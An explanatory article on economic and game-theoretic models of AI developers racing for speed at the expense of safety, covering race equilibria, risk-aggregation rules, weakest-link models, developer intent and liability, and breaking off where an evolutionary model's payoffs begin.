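# Differences among AI developers in economic models of catastrophic harm

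## The basic model: developers who trade safety against speed

Economists and game theorists use mathematical models to study when developers of artificial intelligence (AI) will take enough care to avoid a catastrophe, and which laws, taxes or subsidies would get them to take more. The main actor in these models is the developer, meaning a company, laboratory or state that builds advanced AI and chooses how much care to take. Many are identical-developer models, which simplify the algebra by assuming that all developers have the same aims, beliefs, abilities and liabilities (what the law would make them pay for harm). Actual developers differ in all four respects, and some of the models' conclusions change when those differences are included.

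A developer gains from being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the ordinary business reasons: a company that arrives early can patent its inventions or keep them secret, win customers who will later find it costly to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. Being careful slows a developer down, because testing a system or delaying its release uses staff, money and time that could have gone into releasing a product sooner. If something goes badly wrong, most of the loss falls on people outside the company.

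Safety investment is the money, computing power or time that a developer spends on lowering the chance of disaster instead of on speed or performance. A courier firm makes a safety investment when it gives up a day's deliveries to replace a van's brakes, which lowers the chance of a crash. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the AI company Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to allow time to protect the model against theft and work on making it behave as intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

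An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the one whose decision caused it. Askell and colleagues use car brakes as their example. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. A buyer can refuse to pay for a car with bad brakes, but a pedestrian has no part in the sale, so without laws that protect pedestrians, the manufacturer has too little reason to spend money on their safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the same problem among AI companies, each of which gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

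A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for any of them. In a football crowd where everyone is standing, nobody can see better by sitting down alone, so everyone stays standing, although they would all see just as well if they all sat.

To judge this outcome, economists compare it with what a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, would choose. Gan makes a similar comparison for AI. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. That rule still differs from a planner's choice because the companies' joint benefit leaves out what customers gain and what everyone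 outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the race that is still a common starting point. The paper began as a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. The model is small enough to work through in full.

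In the basic model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, so adding safety slows a team by an equal amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

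The number µ sets how much capability matters relative to dropping precautions. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping its precautions. If µ is 10, differences in capability will usually outweigh that gain. If µ is 0.1, the most reckless team wins, and the equilibrium safety level is close to zero.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a number between 0 and 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

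Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium. Teams might reach it by trimming their precautions little by little in response to one another, until no team would gain from a further cut. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capability, and the paper covers three cases. The running example below has two teams, enmity of 1 and µ = 1.5.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues were thinking of an organization that may know its budget and staff very well but have no idea how hard AI is to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε.

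- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/µ.
- In the cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if that number is 1 or more. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

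In the example, s = 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the risk is 25%. The teams don't stay at full safety because, if both chose s = 1, a team that cut safety by one percentage point would gain about 0.67 of a point in expected value and lose only 0.5. At s = 0.75, the gain from a further cut has fallen to 0.5, which equals the loss, so neither team has a reason to cut further.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', the most capable team always wins in equilibrium, and each team chooses a safety level of s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. For µ below en − e + 1, the overall risk is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). Above that point, it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

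With the example's numbers, a team that draws x chooses a safety level of s = x/2. A draw of 0.5 leads to a safety level of 0.25, and the maximum draw of 1.5 leads to 0.75. The higher of two random draws between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, so the winner's safety level averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

In the final case, every team knows every team's capability. The leader's choice of safety now depends on Δ, the capability gap between the best team and the runner-up. The leader takes as much care as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2, the runner-up has 0.7, and e = 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.7. The runner-up could match that score only by dropping its safety to zero, and a win with zero safety is a certain disaster, so it has no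 reason to try. If the leader had chosen 0.6 instead, the runner-up could have won with a safety level just under 0.1. That would be a terrible gamble, but a team with e = 1 prefers it to losing.

The risk in this case is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is above e, the risk is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). In the example, the risk is 51.9%.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams, with the running example in the third column and two variations beside it.

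| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | e = 1, µ = 1.5 | e = 0.5, µ = 1.5 | e = 1, µ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 50% | 33% | 15% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 52% | 30% | 30% |

Lower enmity and a higher µ both reduce the risk in every row, while having more teams usually increases it. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, but that µ depends mostly on the technology. Surprisingly, the teams that know nothing are the safest in every column.

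### Why knowledge raises the risk

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety deeply, because its precautions only matter if it wins, and it probably won't. In the example, a team with a capability of 0.5 wins one time in three, so it loses only a third of a point for each point of safety it cuts, while a team that doesn't know its own capability would lose half a point.

Weak teams mostly lose, so their safety cuts would be fairly harmless on their own. But the cuts bring their scores closer to those of the strong teams. The possible scores span a range of 1.5 when no team knows any team's capability, and 0.75 when each team knows its own. In the narrower range, each point of safety a team gives up raises its chance of winning by twice as much, so the strong teams cut safety too. The strongest possible team chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same level every team chooses when capabilities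 are unknown, and all the others choose lower levels.

Making capabilities public has a more mixed effect. If two strong teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4 and each knows only its own, the winner's safety is 0.75. If both numbers are public, the gap of 0.1 lowers the leader's safety to 0.1, and disaster is 90% likely. But publicity helps if the runner-up has only 0.3, because the leader sees that it is far ahead and takes full precautions. Without that information, its safety would still be 0.75. In the running example these effects nearly cancel. The 1.9 points of extra risk come from the one race in nine where the gap is larger than 1, because the part of the lead beyond 1 can't make a completely safe team any safer.

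As µ grows, the chance of a dangerous winner falls faster with private knowledge than with public knowledge. With private knowledge, a winner is dangerous if its capability is low, which requires every team to have drawn a low number, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public knowledge, a winner is dangerous if it has a close rival, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ. This is why the last column of the table shows 15% for private knowledge and 30% for public knowledge. At lower enmity the order can flip, as it does in the fourth column.

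This result should probably not carry much weight as a guide to policy. It depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) call a strong assumption in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. When luck can also decide the race, they find that public information is less risky than private information, except where small leads are close to decisive. The most striking numbers also use e = 1, which means that a company is indifferent between a rival's success and a global catastrophe, and few companies are likely to be.

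The more basic and more robust result is that teams can end up in a dangerous race even though all of them would prefer a safe one. With two teams and e = 1, a team's expected payoff is half the chance of avoiding disaster. If both took full precautions, each would get 0.5. In equilibrium each gets less, even before counting harm to bystanders: 0.375 when neither knows either team's capability, 0.25 when each knows only its own, and 0.24 when both capabilities are public.

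That result holds only if safety slows developers down and speed is worth having. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that speed may not be worth having, since a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. There is also some competitive pressure toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once recruits told them this. If care attracts good staff, some of it adds to a team's score, and the equilibrium is safer than the formulas imply. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and the evidence is one executive's experience of hiring. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in the same essay.

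### What the model lets differ

Heterogeneity means difference among developers in some trait that affects their choices. Armstrong and colleagues let teams differ only in capability, not in how careful they are by temperament or how strict a court they face. All teams draw their capability from the same range, so they are identical before the draw. When no team knows its capability, the difference can't affect anyone's choice, and the teams behave as they would in a model with identical developers. In the other two cases, teams choose different safety levels, but only because they drew different capabilities.

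The teams are the same in every other respect. Each feels the same enmity e toward every other team. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that enmity could vary between teams, but they don't develop the idea. The teams also share the same beliefs. They all know that a safety level of s means a probability of disaster of 1 − s, and none of them thinks the danger is exaggerated. A disaster is worth 0 to each team, which, as Bova and colleagues point out, amounts to assuming that it hurts them all equally. Nobody pays compensation afterward, so a rich company and a poor one have the same reasons to be careful. The model also leaves out customers and bystanders, so a disaster that killed a billion people would count as 0, the same as one that ruined only the teams.

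Newer models have much richer dynamics but often still treat developers as symmetric. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. One firm can get ahead, but the same formula determines both firms' profits, and a disaster ends profits for both. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down together would be easier to sustain if the firms gave any weight to society's losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the symmetric two-player race as standard in this kind of modeling, but notes that real players are likely to differ in how much they invest in safety research and how much they would lose in a shared catastrophe.

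Developers can differ in five traits, most of which correspond to something that Armstrong and colleagues hold fixed. Intent is what a developer is trying to achieve, including how much it cares about harm to other people; enmity captures only the small part of this that concerns rivals. Beliefs are a developer's estimates of how likely a disaster is and how much precautions would reduce that likelihood. Capability is how quickly a developer could build advanced AI at a given level of care (c in the model). Safety investment is the money, computing power or time a developer puts into lowering the risk. It depends partly on the other traits, since a developer that fears disaster or has a comfortable lead will tend to invest more. Responsibility is the share of the harm that a developer would be legally liable for, together with its ability to pay. A start-up with a few million dollars and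 one of the world's largest companies could cause the same catastrophe and lose very different amounts in court.

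## How one developer's risk becomes everyone's risk

Risk aggregation is the rule that combines each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe into the total chance of one. Models of AI development mainly use three such rules, and the choice of rule determines how inaccurate a model becomes when it replaces a mixed group of developers with average ones.

When risks are independent, each developer can cause a disaster on its own, for reasons unrelated to what happens at the others. Everyone is safe only if every developer avoids disaster, so if developer i has a risk of pᵢ, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses this rule as its base case. The rule fits accidents that start inside one company, such as a fault in training a model or the theft of a model from the company's servers. In Gan's race, too, the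 companies' hazards add up, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out what all of them stood to gain.

With winner-only risk, only the developer that wins the race can cause a disaster. If wᵢ is developer i's chance of winning, the total risk is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ. Armstrong and colleagues use this rule, which fits a world where the first sufficiently powerful AI determines what happens next, so the losers' unfinished systems never do harm.

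Under weakest-link risk, the least careful developer alone sets the total risk, which equals the largest pᵢ. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city wall of uneven height, where the city's chance of holding out depends on the lowest point. In AI, the rule fits disasters that depend on one unknown fact that is the same for everyone. Suppose AI systems become uncontrollable once they have more than a certain amount of freedom to act, and nobody knows how much. If the developer that allows the most freedom is under the limit, then everyone who allows less is under it too. The more careful developers add nothing to the total risk, because they exceed the limit only if the least careful one does too.

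Suppose four developers each carry a 1% risk and a fifth carries 20%. Their average is 4.8%, so a model that treats the five as identical would assign each a 4.8% risk.

| Rule | Four at 1%, one at 20% | Five at 4.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 23.2% | 21.8% |
| Winner-only, equal chances of winning | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Winner-only, careless developer wins half the time | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Weakest-link | 20% | 4.8% |

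Averaging the developers' risks barely changes the estimate of total risk when the risks are independent. In both groups the individual risks sum to 24%, and the total risk is lower only because two or more developers might each cause a disaster. This overlap is slightly more likely when all five developers are moderately dangerous. But under weakest-link risk, averaging understates the total risk by about three-quarters.

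Under the winner-only rule, the average gives the right answer if the careless developer is no more likely than the others to win, which is doubtful. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests that developers who spend less on safety may scale up their systems sooner, so the least careful developers would have the most powerful AI. He adds that responsible developers may also have better access to resources and talent, which would have the opposite effect. The total risk could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on who tends to win.

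Real risks probably lie somewhere between independent and weakest-link. Developers face some of the same technical problems, and Carlsmith points out that if AI is easy to make safe, it will tend to be easy for all of them. The mixed group's total risk is 20% under the weakest-link rule and 23.2% if the risks are independent, while the averaged group's total rises from 4.8% to 21.8%. How the risks are related therefore matters much more to a modeler who knows only the average than to one who knows that one developer is especially dangerous. Jensen and colleagues note that some of their policy conclusions about subsidies also depend on the choice of rule.

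### A race with a shared, unknown limit

The discussion so far takes each developer's risk as given, but developers choose how careful to be, partly in response to one another. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) starts from the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb. In 1942, some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. This was a weakest-link risk because Germany also had a bomb project, and if a large enough explosion could ignite the atmosphere, a bomb from either country could have killed everyone.

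In the model, N developers each choose a number x, from 0 up to some maximum. Polborn calls x a degree of restraint, but "looseness" is clearer because a higher x means less restraint. For AI, x measures how much the system may do independently. A looser system is stronger but more dangerous. If any developer's looseness reaches a threshold, ω*, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Nobody knows the threshold, but the developers agree on F(x), the probability that it is at or below x. The total risk is therefore F(x_max), where x_max is the highest looseness any developer chooses. Very low levels of x are completely safe, and even the highest possible x might be harmless.

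If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize. Developer i wins with probability xᵢᵅ/(x₁ᵅ + x₂ᵅ + … + x_Nᵅ), where α determines how much a looser system improves a developer's chance of winning. When α is close to 0, all developers have nearly the same chance. With two developers and α = 3, the one with a 10% looser system wins 57% of the time, and with α = 30 it wins 95%.

A catastrophe costs every developer 1, and losing the contest safely is worth 0. Winning is worth πᵢ to developer i. Its expected payoff is therefore

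Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)] × (its chance of winning) × πᵢ − F(x_max).

The developers differ only in their prize value, πᵢ. A developer with π = 0.1 would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk to raise its chance of winning by ten points. One with π = 0 would accept no extra risk. Polborn sees that attitude in a remark by Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who recalled thinking it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Compton later agreed to go ahead if the calculated odds of disaster were below about three in a million, so his π was slightly above 0.

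### Why the cautious copy the reckless

Any developer stricter than its loosest rival can loosen its system to match without changing the total risk, which already depends only on that rival. Matching raises the developer's chance of winning, so it will loosen if it places any value on winning. In any equilibrium where developers don't choose at random, all of them therefore choose the same x, however differently they value the prize.

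A shared level can last only if no developer gains by leaving it. A developer that tightens on its own lowers its chance of winning without reducing the risk, because the others keep the risk where it was. A developer that loosens gains an edge but raises the risk for everyone, including itself. Loosening is worthwhile only for a developer that values the prize enough, so the one with the highest π is the first to be tempted. If that developer has no reason to loosen, neither do the others, so the equilibrium depends only on the highest π.

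Polborn puts this in a formula. If π is the highest prize value, a shared level x below the maximum can last only if

[(N − 1)/N²] × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x).

The left side measures the temptation to loosen. The ε(x) on the right is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when looseness rises by 1%. If a little more looseness barely affects survival, the most eager developer has little reason to hold back.

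In his worked example, risk rises in a straight line with looseness, so F(x) = γx for some constant γ. The chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium, meaning the least risky one, is then

1/[1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

The total risk does not depend on the constant γ. If the technology were twice as dangerous, the developers would be half as loose, and the total risk would be the same.

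If two developers have α = 3, and a cautious one values winning at 0.01 while an eager one values it at 0.1, the formula gives a risk of 1/(1 + 4 × 1.05/0.3) = 1/15, or about 6.7%. A model of identical developers with the average value of 0.055 would give about 3.9%. If both developers valued winning at 0.01, the risk would be only 0.7%.

At a risk of 6.7%, the eager developer no longer gains by loosening further. Another 1% of looseness would raise its chance of winning by 0.75 of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.0007 to it, but the added danger would cancel that gain. For the cautious developer, the loss from the added danger would be more than nine times the gain, so it would never have loosened this far first. But its rival is already at 6.7%. If the cautious developer kept its own system half as loose, its chance of winning would fall from one in two to one in nine and the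 risk would still be 6.7%, so it loosens to match its rival.

The two companies have identical safety rules but don't care equally about catastrophe, so an outsider can't tell from the rules alone which one to persuade or regulate. The choice matters because halving the cautious developer's prize value would not change the risk, while halving the eager one's would cut it to about 3.5%. Treating the developers as identical works in this example if both are given the eager developer's prize value of 0.1, but giving both the average value leads to an error.

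As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, both developers would prefer a much safer race. At 6.7%, their expected payoffs are about −0.06 for the cautious one and −0.02 for the eager one, but both would be positive if the two developers together cut their looseness almost to zero. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result from a different model, in which firms can keep racing toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work) even when reaching it has negative expected value. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The school says this helps explain why some AI executives warn publicly about the technology while building it as fast as they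 can. That is plausible, but executives who didn't mean the warnings could behave the same way.

### How well the result holds up

The exact match between developers depends on looseness being free. Lifting a restriction may cost nothing, but more computing power costs money, and Polborn also discusses a version in which x is a costly investment. Developers with similar prize values still choose the same level, but one with a much lower value may choose less. In the two-developer example, an even chance at the prize is worth about 0.047 to the eager developer and less than 0.005 to the cautious one. If matching the other developer's level cost 0.01, only the eager developer would find it worthwhile. Differences in behavior would then be some evidence of differences in aims. The most eager developer would still set the total risk, although a high enough cost would restrain it too.

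The match also depends on weakest-link risk. If each developer's AI had an independent chance of going wrong, a strict developer that loosened its system would add to the total danger, even if its rivals' systems were looser still. Cautious developers would then have a reason to stay stricter than the rest.

Economists who study other weakest-link problems have often been more hopeful. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 example of a low-lying island where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. A resident who builds a low dyke is left with a flooded house, so residents can't do little and rely on the efforts of others, as people are tempted to do with most public goods. Varian shows that if the residents are identical, the best equilibrium is what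 a social planner would choose, however many residents there are.

The result is less encouraging when the residents differ. In Varian's version, everyone values protection equally, but some find building more expensive. A planner would raise the dykes until the last bit of protection was worth the residents' average cost. Left to themselves, the residents stop where it is worth the highest cost, because the resident with that cost won't build further and the others gain nothing by building above the lowest dyke. A model that gave everyone the average cost would therefore predict the planner's dyke, which is higher than the one the residents would actually build. With more residents, the highest cost is likely to be higher and the protection worse. Hirshleifer's (1985) *From weakest-link to best-shot*, which corrects a diagram in his original article, likewise puts the equilibrium for two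 people at the lower of their preferred heights, with the efficient height between the two.

AI developers are in a worse position than the islanders. A resident who builds a low dyke saves some building costs but gains no advantage over the neighbors, while a developer with a loose system is more likely to win the prize. This is why Polborn's results are gloomier than Hirshleifer's, even though both use the weakest-link rule. Brooks points out that a worried islander could stop depending on the neighbors by building a dyke around their own land. There is no obvious equivalent for a catastrophe that reaches everyone.

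Another reason for caution about the 6.7% is that it describes only the best equilibrium. In the linear example, every riskier shared level is also an equilibrium, up to no restraint at all. If everyone else has dropped all restraint, a developer that keeps some falls behind and gains nothing. Hirshleifer argued that people would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and Polborn notes that they would if they moved one after another.

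Laboratory evidence is less encouraging. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) describes a weakest-link game that groups of 14 to 16 students played repeatedly. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If all chose 7, they earned $1.30 each, and if all chose 1, they earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only 10 cents. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were choosing 1. The experiment probably overstates the problem for AI, because the leading developers are few and can talk to each other, while the students were in large groups and couldn't. Still, 6.7% is better read as a minimum than as a forecast.

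The prospects are better when firms can keep changing their speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the shared risk depends only on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. A firm that is behind can catch up without adding risk, as Polborn's cautious developer can, so the firms again tend toward equality. But here the leader can pause at the safe limit, let its rival catch up, and then advance alongside it only as fast as safety knowledge allows.

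Whether the firms can sustain a safe pace depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would deter racing as much as the actual risk does. Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, and safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)a, all-out racing is not an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, the firms may either race or keep to a safe pace. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

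In Polborn's model, complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, because a developer that is level with its rivals can't lower the risk alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with a lead can lower the risk alone, at least until its rival catches up, and it will do so if the danger is great enough. But both firms in that model have the same profit formula, so it can't show what would happen if one were much more eager than the other.

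### The number of developers

Polborn finds that adding developers reduces the risk of catastrophe, whereas in most problems with externalities, adding people makes things worse. With α = 3 and a highest prize value of 0.1, the risk in the best equilibrium falls from 6.7% with two developers to 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. This happens because a slight edge is less likely to win the contest when there are more rivals, while a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many others it kills. The result holds whenever the highest prize value is at most 1, which means no developer would take an even gamble between winning and catastrophe.

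This comparison keeps the most eager developer's value fixed as the group grows, but a larger group is more likely to contain someone extreme. Carlsmith makes this argument about AI that can plan and pursue its own goals. Once a few developers can build such systems, more will follow unless somebody prevents it, and they will differ in beliefs, values and incentives. Some will be overconfident about their safety work or care more about profit than about harm to society. Others will face little pressure from regulators or courts. If one developer in twenty is careless, a group of two has about a 10% chance of including a careless one, and a group of ten has about a 40% chance.

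Carlsmith notes that a careless developer would do little damage if safe AI turns out to be easy for everyone to build. He also points out that competitors in many industries have uneven standards without racing to the bottom. In pharmaceuticals, for example, regulation, liability and market pressure may have set the minimum standard high enough. In his view, how AI will compare is an empirical question.

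Polborn's formula can be used to compare the two effects. With two cautious developers, each with a prize value of 0.01, the risk is 0.74%. Adding a third with the same value would lower the risk slightly, to 0.66%, while adding a third with a value of 0.1 would raise it to 6.1%. The newcomer's prize value matters far more than the presence of one more competitor. A model with identical developers can't show this, because every newcomer in it is the same as the existing developers.

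In later models, adding developers raises the risk even when they are all alike. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Those figures assume that each company carries a smaller share of the industry's danger as the number of companies grows, and that it ignores the rest. When Gan instead keeps the danger from each company's research fixed, companies may do less research as rivals join, but total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one company to five.

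Polborn's 2025 result therefore looks like the exception. A newcomer that is at least as careful as the other developers adds no danger of its own under weakest-link risk, but even a careful newcomer adds some when the risks are independent.

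## Intent: what a developer wants and how much it cares about victims

In Polborn's model, a developer may have a low prize value because it would gain little from winning or because it is strongly averse to killing people. Its choices in the model are the same either way. But developers with these two motives respond differently to fines, compensation and competition, so it helps to include a separate parameter for concern for victims.

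The illustration below adds that number to the usual economic model of accidents, with hypothetical figures. A developer spends x on precaution, and the chance of disaster, p(x), falls as x rises. A disaster does harm H to its victims, and the developer then pays them L in compensation. It chooses x to minimize

x + p(x)[L + w(H − L)].

H − L is the loss that victims still bear after compensation, and w is the weight the developer gives to that loss. The part in square brackets is the developer's stake, which combines the money it would lose in a disaster with its concern for victims' uncompensated loss. If H is 100, L is 20 and the chance of disaster is 1/(1 + x), the developer's best choice of x is the square root of the stake, minus 1.

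| Developer | w | Stake | Precaution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the harm | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Indifferent to the harm | 0 | 20 | 3.5 | 22% |
| Gives it some weight | 0.5 | 60 | 6.7 | 13% |
| Counts it in full | 1 | 100 | 9 | 10% |

The developer in the last row takes as much care as a social planner would. Moving from indifference to half weight on victims' losses lowers the risk by nine percentage points, and moving from half to full weight lowers it by only three more. In the top row, the developer gets satisfaction worth 20 from the victims' remaining loss of 80, which exactly offsets the compensation it pays. A developer with w below −0.25 would gain from causing the disaster, but a model in which the only choice is precaution can't represent that.

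If L equals H, intent makes no difference. Victims are left with no uncompensated loss, so w multiplies zero and all four developers have a stake of 100. Even a developer that hates its victims would take full care, because it would have to compensate them for all the harm it caused.

### Malice, recklessness and error

A malicious developer acts to hurt people. A reckless one knows the danger but accepts it because it gives the victims too little weight, w. A developer that makes an honest error misjudges the danger, p(x), and this can happen at any w. Suppose a developer counts victims in full but believes the danger is a fifth of what it is. It acts as if its stake were 20, so it takes the same precautions as an indifferent developer that judges the danger correctly.

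An outsider who sees only the precautions can't tell the indifferent developer from the mistaken one, but they need different remedies. Raising compensation from 20 to 100 would bring the indifferent developer's precautions up to the planner's level, but it wouldn't change the mistaken developer's, because that developer was already counting the full 100. The mistaken developer needs better information.

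Statements about safety are often just as ambiguous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. The people running several of these programs dismissed safety concerns. Some may not have cared about the danger, while others may sincerely have thought it was small.

A developer's intent is also separate from its users' intent. A company with w = 1 can sell a model to a customer who wants to build a weapon. Hostile customers raise p(x) at every level of precaution, and precaution then includes screening customers and refusing dangerous requests. They don't change the company's w, but a company with a low w will spend too little on keeping them out.

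### Fines, and deaths that nobody can compensate

A fine goes to the state, so the victims still bear all of H and the developer's stake becomes L + wH. Deaths have much the same effect, because a court-ordered payment may help the family but restores nothing to the person who died. More generally, if a share θ of the payment repairs the victims' loss, the stake is L + w(H − θL), where θ is 1 for full compensation and 0 for a fine.

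| Developer's w | 20 in compensation | 20 as a fine | 100 in compensation | 100 as a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | −5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 200 |

The planner's stake is 100 in every case, because a fine only transfers money. To give every developer the same stake, the state would have to fine the malicious one 125, the indifferent one 100, the half-caring one 50 and the fully caring one nothing. Legislators can't set these fines because they can't observe w, the weight a developer puts on harm to victims. They wouldn't need to know w if victims were fully compensated, but the dead can't be, so intent matters most in disasters that kill people.

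A single fine equal to the harm is still a good compromise in this example. The cost of precaution plus the expected harm is 19 at the planner's level of care. With a fine of 100, this total stays between 19 and 20.2 for all four developers, but it rises to 25.8 if an indifferent developer owes only 20. When intent is unknown, setting the penalty too high for developers that care adds much less to the total than setting it too low for those that don't. These results assume that the developer can pay the fine.

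### Which developers penalties can reach

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offense with the expected penalty. In the simplest version, a person who faces a penalty F with probability q offends if the gain is larger than qF. If a developer has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, a fine of 400 deters it as much as a certain fine of 100. Because catching offenders costs much more than collecting fines, Becker's analysis favors heavy fines over heavy policing.

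George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that if a minor offense already carries the maximum penalty, an offender has no reason to stop at the minor offense. Similarly, an AI company that would go bankrupt after killing a thousand people has no further financial reason to avoid killing a million.

Penalties reduce risk most when the developer is indifferent to victims, because its only stake in a disaster is what it might have to pay. In the illustration, raising the compensation it would owe from 20 to 100 cuts the chance of disaster from 22% to 10%. The same increase cuts the chance only from 13% to 10% for a half-caring developer and doesn't change it for a fully caring one.

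A malicious developer will still take some care as long as the expected fine is larger than the value it places on the harm. With w = −0.25, a fine above 25 is enough if the developer is certain to pay it. With w = −3, the fine has to be above 300, or above 1,200 if the chance of paying is one in four. A group that is ready to die, or that expects no court to survive, will ignore any penalty. Only prevention works against such a group, such as denying it advanced chips or stopping it from stealing another developer's model. In his 1980s work on incapacitation, Steven Shavell made the corresponding point about prison, which can be worthwhile even when it deters nobody, because it keeps dangerous people away from potential victims.

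A large enough catastrophe weakens after-the-fact penalties for every kind of developer, since a ruined legal system can't collect them. Fines for conduct before any harm, such as skipping a required test, avoid this problem. An inspector can find a missing test fairly reliably, so the fine can be small enough for the developer to pay. These fines should work well on indifferent developers but less well on malicious ones, which have strong reason to work in secret.

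### Dispositions that spread by imitation

Deterrence theory assumes that developers weigh the consequences of their actions, while evolutionary models assume that each developer has a disposition, which it changes mainly by copying a more successful rival. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, apply this evolutionary approach to races between pairs of developers drawn from a population of 100.

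In each round, two developers share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. Working safely costs 1 and gives a speed of 1, while working unsafely costs nothing and gives a speed of 1.5. Ignoring the chance that someone exposes an unsafe developer, each round's payoffs are as follows.

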